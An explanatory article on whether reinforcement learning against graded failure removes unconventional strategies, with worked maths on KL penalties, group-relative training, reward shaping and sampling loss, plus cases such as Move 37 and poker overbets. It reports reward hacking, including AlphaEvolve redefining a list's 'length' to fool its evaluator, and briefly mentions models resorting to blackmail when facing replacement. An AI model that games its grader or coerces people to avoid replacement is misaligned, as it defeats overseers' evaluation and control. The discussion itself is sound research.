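# Does training AI systems against failure remove unconventional strategies that work?

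## What training against failure means and which strategies are at stake

Many AI systems learn by attempting tasks and having their attempts graded. A training program then adjusts the system to make attempts graded as successes more likely and attempts graded as failures less likely. Training against failure is the second of these adjustments. Programs that learned from graded attempts play Go and chess better than any human, and developers now use the same approach to teach language models to write software and solve mathematical problems.

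AI systems often reach a goal in ways that nobody designed. An unconventional strategy is a method that the designers did not expect and that the untrained system rarely uses. It may be a discovery or a cheat, and often it is a mistake. People who hope that training removes unconventional strategies may therefore have different strategies in mind from people who fear that it does.

### Policies, rewards and graders

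Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, adjusts a system's policy. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do, given as a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The thermostat reads the room temperature and turns a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the policy settles on heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone because that earns more reward, even though the designer supplied only the reward and never wrote down that rule.

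The grader is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test, a program, a person or another model. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. For a delivery robot that would be a whole delivery, and for a language model it is usually one full answer to one question. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes the usual scoring, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 or −1, and only final correctness counts. A bizarre derivation therefore earns the same reward as a textbook one if both end in the same number.

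Training lowers the probability of a failed answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples a group of answers, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to those weights. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would produce the same weights, because the subtraction and division cancel the difference.

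If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, no answer's score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

### How developers train a language model

A base model is a language model before the training stage under discussion. Often it has only been trained to continue text. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers to example questions by raising the probability of each successive word in those answers. This stage includes no examples of failure.

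Preference training also discourages some answers. People compare pairs of answers, and in the classic version a second model, the reward model, is trained to approximate their judgement by predicting which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly and less likely to produce those it scores badly.

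Verifiable-reward training replaces that approximation with a check. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns its reward if a program finds 77 in the answer box, and a model asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers earns it if the function passes a set of tests. In Lambert's account, training samples several answers to many questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and goes back to the same questions. A run may revisit a problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning passes over its examples once or twice. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) notes that the model no longer has to match a reference output, only to maximise the verifier's reward. Imitation gives a model little reason to use an unconventional strategy that is absent from the examples, but a checker that tests only the result rewards any strategy that produces a correct one.

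A KL penalty also changes what the reward favours. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a chosen constant, β. To calculate the divergence, take the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

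The penalty for diverging from the base model only weakly protects its rarer methods. Suppose the base model uses some method in 1 percent of its answers, and training eliminates that method but keeps the others in the same proportions. The divergence is then about 0.01. If β, the penalty's weight, is 0.1, the penalty is a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimise and partly to let the model explore further from where it began.

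Reward shaping means adding extra rewards or penalties along the way to guide learning towards the final goal. It helps when the final reward is rare, because a system that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states that an arbitrary extra reward can change which policy is best. For example, a penalty for leaving the marked path can make that path the best choice even where an unmarked one is quicker.

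Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged if designers assign a value to each situation and reward the system for the change in value as it moves between situations, with the usual discounting of later rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this works because, from a given starting point, these extra rewards add up to the same total for every policy. The rewards and penalties commonly added in language-model training, such as small rewards for the expected format and penalties for length, generally do not have this form. Under a length penalty, a correct answer reached by a long, unfamiliar route receives less reward than one reached by a short, familiar route.

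### Four cases

A firm trains a robot to deliver parcels to customers' doors on time, without damage or nuisance. The designers expect it to keep to the pavements. One day in training, it takes an unmarked passage between two houses and arrives five minutes early.

This was a good idea if the passage is a public footpath that the map-makers missed, but not if it runs through somebody's garden. Whether training encourages it depends on what the grader checks. The grader may check only that the parcel arrived on time, or it may also fail any trip that leaves a route marked on the map.

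| | Public footpath: serves the intended goal | Private garden: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader checks arrival only, and accepts** | A real shortcut becomes more likely | Trampled flowerbeds become more likely |
| **Grader also checks the map, and rejects** | A real shortcut becomes less likely | Trampled flowerbeds become less likely |

The robot does the same thing in all four cells. Training responds to the difference between the rows, but it can respond to the difference between the columns only through the grader. Switching on the map check stops the trespassing but also stops the robot from using the footpath. To stop only the trespassing, the firm would need a grader that distinguishes footpaths from gardens, and designers who had never heard of the passage had no particular reason to build one.

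Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, is the standard example of an unexpected method that serves the goal and earns reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a move no human would have recommended.

Reward hacking is earning a high score from the grader without achieving what the designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying another's homework to get the marks. Reward hacking can take real ingenuity. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users of AlphaEvolve describe such cases in mathematical research. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite candidate programs and an evaluation function to score the results. In one case, it had created a new type of list for which "length" meant something else.

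Human poker experts once rejected a method that works, as a grader might. For years top players avoided overbets, bets far larger than the pot, because they associated them with bad players who push all their chips in for no reason. Libratus, a program that defeated leading professionals in 2017, overbet freely and won. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes its developer Noam Brown as saying that the technique has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. A grader built from expert opinion in 2016 would probably have marked many of those bets as errors, but scoring by money won favoured the program that made them.

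The remaining cell holds strategies that are strange, useless and rejected, and it is presumably the fullest. Losing these strategies does no harm, as with the untrained thermostat that repeatedly switches its heater on and off.

### What "removed" can mean

Saying that training removes a strategy could mean that the system never tries it again, tries it less often, or can no longer carry it out. These claims differ considerably in their implications and in the evidence they require.

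The adjustment directly makes a strategy less likely to be tried, and the same thing happens to people. Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a silent version of the board game Diplomacy, tended to play Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval power. The opening is all-or-nothing, and it worked very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says that humans "get trained out of" such an approach as they gain experience, because holding back gives steadier results. He suspects that strong players, himself included, could improve their average results by adopting it. He knows the full opening well but still does not play it, because his policy gives it a very low probability.

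Training seldom eliminates a method entirely, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible continuation some probability, however small. If the base model uses a method once in a hundred attempts, the method has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a hundred. If training cuts its rate to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to about 1 percent, and a tester will almost certainly report that the method has gone. With a hundred thousand attempts, the same tester would almost certainly find it. A report that a strategy has disappeared should therefore include the number of attempts.

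The third meaning is the strongest. It applies, for example, when designers make an action unavailable. In one case collected by Dharna and colleagues, a controller learned to stabilize the plasma in a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The method worked but strained the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to use it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it from scratch, so the new controller could not have produced the method however much it was sampled.

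Training against failure doesn't remove any of the actions a model can take. A method would be impossible for a language model only if no change of prompt, number of attempts or modest amount of further training could recover it. Whether that ever happens depends on how training changes the network. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which training a base model further mostly draws out and amplifies what it could already do. If that is right, a suppressed method may well still be in the model. But he expects this view to hold only for comparatively light training, and the leading developers now train much more heavily.

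### The hope and the fear

People who want training to remove unconventional strategies have good examples. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, agents trained to maximise reward in text-based games often reached their goals through unethical actions. In another, language models facing replacement in a simulated workplace resorted to blackmail. In cases like these, the training is meant to remove the strategy.

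The delivery robot shows a problem with this hope. Training against failure suppresses only the harmful methods that the grader rejects, and the rest of training reinforces the harmful methods that the grader accepts. It is also hard to write a grader that catches every harmful method. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a critique agent that checked each experiment before the search began. The agent's prompt included many common patterns that lead to reward hacks, which AlphaEvolve's developers had identified. The agent was effective at spotting common hacks, but reward hacks still commonly emerged during the search. Dharna and colleagues conclude more generally that retraining a model after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent exploits that nobody has foreseen.

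The opposite fear is that discovery depends on the methods training suppresses. Leike and colleagues considered both worries in 2018. They wanted solutions as creative as Move 37 without degenerate ones that exploit a bug in a simulator, and they wrote that loopholes "have to be delineated from desired creative solutions". They proposed learning the reward from the user's own feedback, so that the grader would come to reflect what the user intends. They state that this assumes evaluating an outcome is easier, for many tasks, than producing the right behaviour. Overbetting suggests that it matters a great deal whether the judge evaluates the outcome or the method. Experts who judged the bet itself got it wrong for years, even though anyone could read the winnings. When the result is distant or hard to measure and the only available judge has to look at the method, an unfamiliar method is at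 a disadvantage.

Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues still call it a "fundamental challenge" to align models with human values without diminishing their creativity. They point out that optimisation does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. Their anecdotes are good evidence that training can produce unconventional strategies of both kinds, but much weaker evidence about how many it suppresses, because people would not have submitted anecdotes about strategies that stopped appearing without anyone noticing.

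They also take up an argument from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that would apply even if the grader were perfect. The book argues that the early steps towards a difficult discovery seldom look like progress by any fixed measure. An attempt that fails a fair test today may be the one that a later success would have built on, but training against failure still makes that attempt less likely.

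## Theory and simulation: what a reward keeps and what learning from samples loses

Training can remove a working strategy because the highest-scoring policy doesn't use it, or because the strategy rarely appeared in the samples, even though the highest-scoring policy would keep it. When training includes a KL penalty, a short derivation gives the highest-scoring policy exactly. The losses caused by sampling are harder to calculate, and researchers have mostly studied them in simulations small enough to track every probability.

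### The highest-scoring policy

Take a single question. Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y) the probability that the base model gives it. With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The sum runs over all possible answers. Since R(y) equals β · log(exp(R(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

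J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution, J becomes β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum only when π equals π*.

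*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this derivation for language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov had already obtained the result in control theory in 2005 and 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The best policy takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the base model.

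Suppose the base model solves a problem by an ordinary method in 20 percent of its answers and by an unusual method in 2 percent, and gets it wrong in the other 78 percent. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. The multiplier is then e², or about 7.39, for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

| | Base model | Best policy, fair grader | Best policy, grader fails the unusual method |
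|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary method** | 20% | 61% | 65% |
| **Unusual method** | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| **Wrong answers** | 78% | 32% | 34% |

With a fair grader, training against failure makes the unusual method three times as common, because it gains some of the probability that wrong answers lose. It is still only a tenth as common as the ordinary method.

If the grader consistently marks the unusual method wrong, the method's share of answers falls instead of rising. The method gets the same multiplier as a wrong answer, and its share drops below 1 percent. A smaller β makes the mistake reduce that share much further. With β at 0.1, an accurate grader would raise the share to about 9 percent, while a mistaken one would cut it to about one answer in 220,000.

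*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could give, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. A probability of 1 in 220,000 satisfies the guarantee, but most testers would never see an answer that rare.

### Small differences in reward

The best policy keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers only when their rewards are exactly equal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any two answers with rewards R₁ and R₂, the best policy multiplies that ratio by exp((R₁ − R₂)/β).

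Suppose that the grader adds a bonus of 0.1 for the ordinary method, perhaps because its answers are shorter or human raters prefer familiar work. At β = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the ratio of ordinary to unusual answers by about 1.2, from 10 to 12. At β = 0.01, it multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and find that a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally familiar rival. At that setting, a slight preference in the grader suppresses the unusual method nearly as much as rejecting it outright would.

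A small β can also let an unusual method overtake the ordinary one if it earns slightly more reward. In the worked example, the unusual method starts out ten times rarer, so it needs an extra reward of β · log 10 to become equally likely. That is 1.15 when β is 0.5, but only 0.023 when β is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this relation in a simulation where a familiar answer earned 0.75 and a less familiar one earned 1. The formula predicted that the policy would switch to the less familiar answer once β fell below about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. A weak penalty therefore favors whichever strategy the grader scores higher, whether or not it is conventional.

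GX-Chen and colleagues' title describes collapse even when rewards are equal, which seems to contradict the worked example, but the difference is in what training is expected to achieve. They want every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability, and a method that stays at a tenth of its rival's frequency does not meet that standard. If the concern is whether training removes a method, a rise from 2 percent to 6 percent is a good result.

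GX-Chen and colleagues derive their remedy from the formula. They choose one good, common answer as an anchor and raise the reward of every rarer good answer by β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. All good answers then have the same probability under the best policy. They report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. But the adjustment applies only to answers whose original reward exceeds a threshold, so it doesn't help a good method that the grader scores below it.

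Many developers have dropped the KL penalty, and without it, training can keep amplifying even a tiny difference in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. With enough training, the probability of the higher-reward outcome approaches 100 percent. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. A bonus of 0.1 for the ordinary method would then leave it at about 52 percent and the unusual method at 48.

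Some newer training methods lack the ratio-preserving property. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and then scores each word of the model's own attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the best policy for this kind of training, which favours attempts that become more probable once the model is given the correct answer. Since that answer is usually a typical one, typical attempts gain more than equally correct unusual ones.

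The researchers tested this on a language model that had to find paths through a graph, with some valid routes shorter than others in training. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary graphs, but it failed completely when they cut links on the routes to one of the two targets, so that a model needed to have learned a variety of routes to succeed.

### Shaping rewards and the circling bicycle

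Reward shaping can go wrong even when every extra reward looks sensible. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

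Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the fault with a numerical example. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward is then worth +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that keeps going forward and back gains 1 each time and can accumulate reward without ever reaching the goal.

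Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the formula for extra rewards that avoid this. If Φ(s) is the value, or potential, that the designers assign to state s, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Along a path, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so every policy from a given start collects the same total from the potentials. This preserves the ranking of all policies, including mediocre ones. In Klassen's version, a step back is now penalized by an extra 3, so going forward and back gives a net loss of 2.

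Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, guarantees the same best policies in every task. A penalty may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designers would need to know something about that task to be sure.

The delivery robot shows how an ordinary penalty can go wrong. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step. The marked route takes ten steps, and the passage between the houses takes six, two of them on unmarked cells.

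| | Marked route | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra reward** | 10 | 14 |
| **Penalty of 3 for each unmarked cell** | 10 | 8 |
| **Potential of −3 on each unmarked cell, γ = 1** | 10 | 14 |

Any penalty above 2 per cell means the real shortcut is no longer the best route. With the potential, the robot loses 3 in reward when it enters the passage, loses nothing more as it moves between unmarked cells, and regains the 3 when it leaves. The shortcut remains the best route, whether it crosses a footpath or a garden, so a firm that wants to stop trespassing needs a penalty that changes the best policy.

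The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) covers learners that estimate the future reward from each action in each state. It proves that giving a learner potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding the potentials to its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, a learner with the added rewards and one with the adjusted initial estimates make identical changes to their estimates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between estimates.

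A potential of −3 on the passage therefore has the same effect as an initial guess that those cells are worth 3 less. The robot can correct the guess only by going there, and the guess discourages it from going. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start too low, a learner may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. With optimistic estimates and a predictable environment, it takes only polynomial time.

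This matters because designers usually choose potentials to approximate how good each state is, and they tend to underrate a route they have never heard of. Under the theorem, the route keeps its place in the ranking, but a training run of ordinary length may end before the robot has learned what the route is worth. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compared both kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot, offers some practical reassurance. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to the scale that the designers chose.

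### Losing a method that never failed

Language models can also miss the best policy because of what they happen to try. In the worked example, the unusual method has a 2 percent chance of appearing in each rollout, so a group of eight includes it with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. The ordinary method appears in 83 percent of these groups. Increasing the group to 32 rollouts raises the unusual method's chance to only 48 percent.

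When the unusual method is missing from a group, training doesn't reward it directly. In a simple model where every answer has its own adjustable score, the method's probability then changes only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. It may rise for a while as wrong answers become less likely. But whenever training rewards only the ordinary method in a group, the unusual method's share of the correct answers shrinks.

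The ordinary method also has an advantage on average, even without bad luck. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) calculate that the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities after one update is proportional to the group size and to the difference between those probabilities. A group of eight contains, on average, 1.6 rewarded rollouts that use the ordinary method and 0.16 that use the unusual one, so the ordinary method's score rises ten times as fast. This widens the gap between the two methods and makes the next group more lopsided.

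The objective does little to prevent the loss of unusual methods. Lochab and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one method or all of them. With a penalty, an always-correct policy in the worked example scores slightly higher if it keeps the ten-to-one ratio than if it has dropped the unusual method. The difference is about 0.05 when β is 0.5 and about 0.001 when β is 0.01.

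Lochab and colleagues simulated this process in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. They ran it five times from each of three starting points. When the probabilities of the three correct outputs started in a 4:2:1 ratio, the most likely one came to dominate in every run. When they started exactly equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied by chance. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two dominated in one run each. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the runs would have looked successful to anyone who measured only accuracy.

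The paper compares this to Pólya's urn, a classic model in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so early luck has lasting effects. Every colour in the urn keeps some share for ever, but the toy model's policies ended with most of their probability on one correct output.

A method can still be sampled after its probability falls well below one over the group size, so Lochab and colleagues go too far in calling the loss irreversible at that point. At 0.1 percent, a method appears about once in every 125 groups of eight, and a long training run may return to the same problem many hundreds of times. But if the other seven answers are also correct, all eight get the same reward and the rare method gains nothing. Whether it recovers depends on how often it appears in a group with failures and how much probability it loses between those appearances.

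*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) measured how often such methods recover. Its simulated policy chooses among 300 complete responses. Two separate sets of responses represent two correct methods. Every response in either set earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. In the first experiment, each method had 20 responses and began with about 48 percent of the probability. In 50 trials at each group size (8, 16 and 32 rollouts), the two methods' probabilities diverged, generally more in smaller groups. They stayed equal when calculated without sampling noise.

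The second experiment also varied the starting balance, with 20 responses for one method and 20, 10 or 5 for the other. It combined these starts with the same three group sizes and with β at 0.01 or 0.05, for a total of 900 runs. Li and colleagues called a method under-sampled once a group contained, on average, fewer than one example of it. In 832 of the 900 runs, one of the methods became under-sampled within the first 1,000 updates. About 22 of those 832 runs (2.6 percent) recovered within the next 200 updates.

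In a group of eight, a method counts as under-sampled once its share falls below 12.5 percent, when it is still fairly common. But in the median run, its share then fell quickly towards zero and stayed near it for the rest of the 200 updates. No grader ever marked the lost method wrong, and in many of the runs it had started out exactly as common as the other method.

Other simulations had different results. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a toy policy with equal rewards, the ratio between the correct answers stayed roughly the same. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used 100 actions with two rewarded regions, and standard group training kept both regions at every positive β they tried. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues combined small groups with a weak penalty, though the simulations differ in other ways too. Sampling loss therefore seems to be a real tendency that depends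 on the settings, and those Li and colleagues used are not unusual for language models.

### What the toy models leave out

In these simulations, each answer has its own score, which training can raise or lower without changing the others. A language model uses the same network for every answer to every question. Rewarding a geometric proof on one problem may make geometric proofs more likely on the next, so a method that is rare on one question can survive because it is common on another. The shared network could also make an unusual method less likely on a problem where it would have helped, if habits learned on many routine problems carry over. A toy model with a single question can't show which effect is larger.

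The simulated methods are also perfectly reliable, unlike real ones. A model has to choose a method before it knows whether it will make a mistake carrying it out. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time with the ordinary method but only 50% of the time with the unusual one, because it has had less practice. The average rewards then differ by 0.4. If training could change only the choice of method, and not how well the model carries it out, this difference would multiply the ratio of ordinary to unusual choices by about 55 at β = 0.1. An unconventional strategy could therefore become much less common even if the grader never makes a mistake. Practice might close the gap, but the model practises a method only when it samples it.

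The simulation by Li and colleagues also begins with about 93 to 96 percent of responses correct. Developers who keep only problems of middling difficulty would have excluded such an easy question, leaving less opportunity for the methods' probabilities to drift apart. These models include every method from the start, so they can show how training loses a strategy but not how it finds one. We therefore can't use them to judge whether the losses outweigh the discoveries.

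### Remedies tried on language models

A stronger KL penalty helps preserve unconventional methods that work, but it also preserves mistakes. In the worked example, the best policy at β = 0.5 still gives wrong answers a third of the time. *Anchored Policy Optimization* argues more generally that the penalty pushes the policy to copy the base model's entire distribution, which conflicts with becoming more accurate. Rewarding variety across all answers has a similar flaw. When Lochab and colleagues tried it in their toy model, some of the added variety was wrong outputs.

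Their own method gives extra weight to the less probable correct answers in each group and takes the same amount from the more probable ones. They tested it on three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics problems, and measured pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Average pass@64 was 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points higher than with standard training. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed in two of the models and fell by two points in the smallest.

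This method can only reweight correct answers that appear in the group. Li and colleagues instead bring back answers that have stopped appearing. Before training starts, they sample 128 answers to each problem from the base model and keep up to three correct ones that differ most from one another. During training, they compare each stored answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the base model. They train the model to imitate only the answers that have become less likely, concentrating on the words that have lost the most probability.

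They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@8 is the percentage solved in at least one of eight attempts. Equation variety is the number of distinct equations in the eight answers divided by the total number of equations in them.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | Equation variety |
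|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion parameters: base model** | 20.9 | 44.2 | 0.51 |
| **Standard training** | 24.8 | 45.4 | 0.44 |
| **Training with replay** | 24.9 | 46.9 | 0.48 |
| **1.5 billion parameters: base model** | 36.7 | 59.9 | 0.48 |
| **Standard training** | 37.9 | 60.2 | 0.40 |
| **Training with replay** | 41.2 | 61.1 | 0.43 |

Replay recovered roughly half of the variety that standard training had lost, but pass@8 rose by only 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. The larger model's gain on single attempts is more impressive, but some of it probably comes from training on more correct solutions rather than from preserved variety. When Li and colleagues simply added the same stored answers to the training groups, pass@1 rose to 39.7 even though equation variety fell slightly below that of standard training.

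High variety also doesn't by itself mean that a model performs well. A rival method that rewarded variety directly brought the smaller model's equation variety to 0.99 but lowered its pass@1 to 5.3 percent. When Li and colleagues replayed every stored answer at full strength, whether or not it had become less likely, the larger model kept more of its variety but stayed close to the base model and learned less.

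They also checked whether particular solutions survived, counting a solution as forgotten if the trained model was at least ten times less likely than the base model to produce it word for word. Standard training led to severe forgetting by this measure, whereas replay kept forgetting between 0 and 4 percent, even on test problems the model had not trained on. The measure is strict, because a solution of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes ten times less likely if the probability of each token drops by an average of less than 1 percent. A model could forget a solution in this sense and still use the same method in slightly different words.

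Replay can restore only what the base model produced in those 128 samples and the grader accepted. A method that the base model uses in 2 percent of its answers would have about a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one that it uses in 0.1 percent would have only a 12 percent chance. If the grader wrongly fails a method, the procedure discards it before training begins.

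## Experiments with game-playing and maze-solving agents

Unlike the toy models above, experiments with mazes and games can show agents finding strategies during training as well as losing them. A program can play millions of games, and researchers can repeat the same game while guiding the program with a score for progress, human examples, a penalty for departing from human play, or only the final result.

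### A maze that rewards the wrong turning

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when pursuing a higher score leads away from the solution. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together to get free because pulling them apart doesn't work.

One experiment used a maze in which some corridors run towards the goal but stop at a wall just short of it. A robot that drives into one of these dead ends finishes close to the goal, while a robot on the correct route first has to pass through places much farther away.

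A small neural network steered each simulated robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that worked as a compass pointing to the goal. A program repeatedly copied and altered the networks of the highest-scoring robots and dropped low scorers. This is evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but like training against failure, it makes behaviour that scores badly rarer.

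Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring and kept the other settings the same. The first gave a robot more points the closer it finished to the goal. The second, novelty search, ignored the goal and measured how unusual the finishing point was:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's finishing point, μ₁ to μₖ are the k finishing points nearest to it, taken from the other current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and dist is the squared distance. A robot scored low if it stopped in a crowded dead end and high if it reached an empty part of the maze. The third method assigned scores at random.

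| | Easier maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance to goal** | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| **Novelty** | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| **Random scores** | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even on the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while search by distance needed 56,000. On the hard maze, scoring by distance worked no better than scoring at random.

A robot at the goal still earned the highest distance score. As with potential-based shaping, the scoring left the best behaviour unchanged, but the learner still had to find it. Here the score steered the search away from robots whose descendants might have reached the goal. Rewarding only arrival would probably have worked about as badly, because all the robots would have scored the same until one arrived.

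Novelty search can also fail when new behaviours are too easy to find. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could drive off into empty space, and each slightly different direction counted as new behaviour. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and search by distance in 2, not a significant difference. In the enclosed maze, the robots soon ran out of easy new behaviours and had to learn to steer around walls to reach new places.

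### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a standard type of move, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, says that players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

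AlphaGo also learned from people which moves were likely. Its policy network first learned to predict experts' moves, then trained further by playing against itself (self-play). The figure of 1 in 10,000 presumably came from a network trained on human games.

AlphaGo could still choose the move because it did not play straight from those probabilities. It searched ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the search rule for a later version, which is almost identical to the original program's. At each step, the search explores the move a with the highest value of:

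Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the total number of times the search has explored any move, n(a) is the number of times it has explored move a, and c is a constant.

Suppose the network gives a familiar move a probability of 50 percent and a strange one 0.01 percent, and the two look equally good. The search will first try the strange move after about 5,000 visits to the familiar one. If the continuations turn out well, the strange move's Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. A low probability therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out, as long as the search runs long enough.

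The move baffled experts at first. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators could not begin to judge the move's merits and that the European champion Fan Hui had never seen a human play it. Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move itself was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

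As with the poker overbets, a grader built from expert opinion would probably have rejected the move. One win doesn't prove it was the best move available, but players have since accepted it, and Silver says it is now part of Go knowledge. His colleague Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found human players had improved by learning from the creative moves of superhuman programs.

People can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000.

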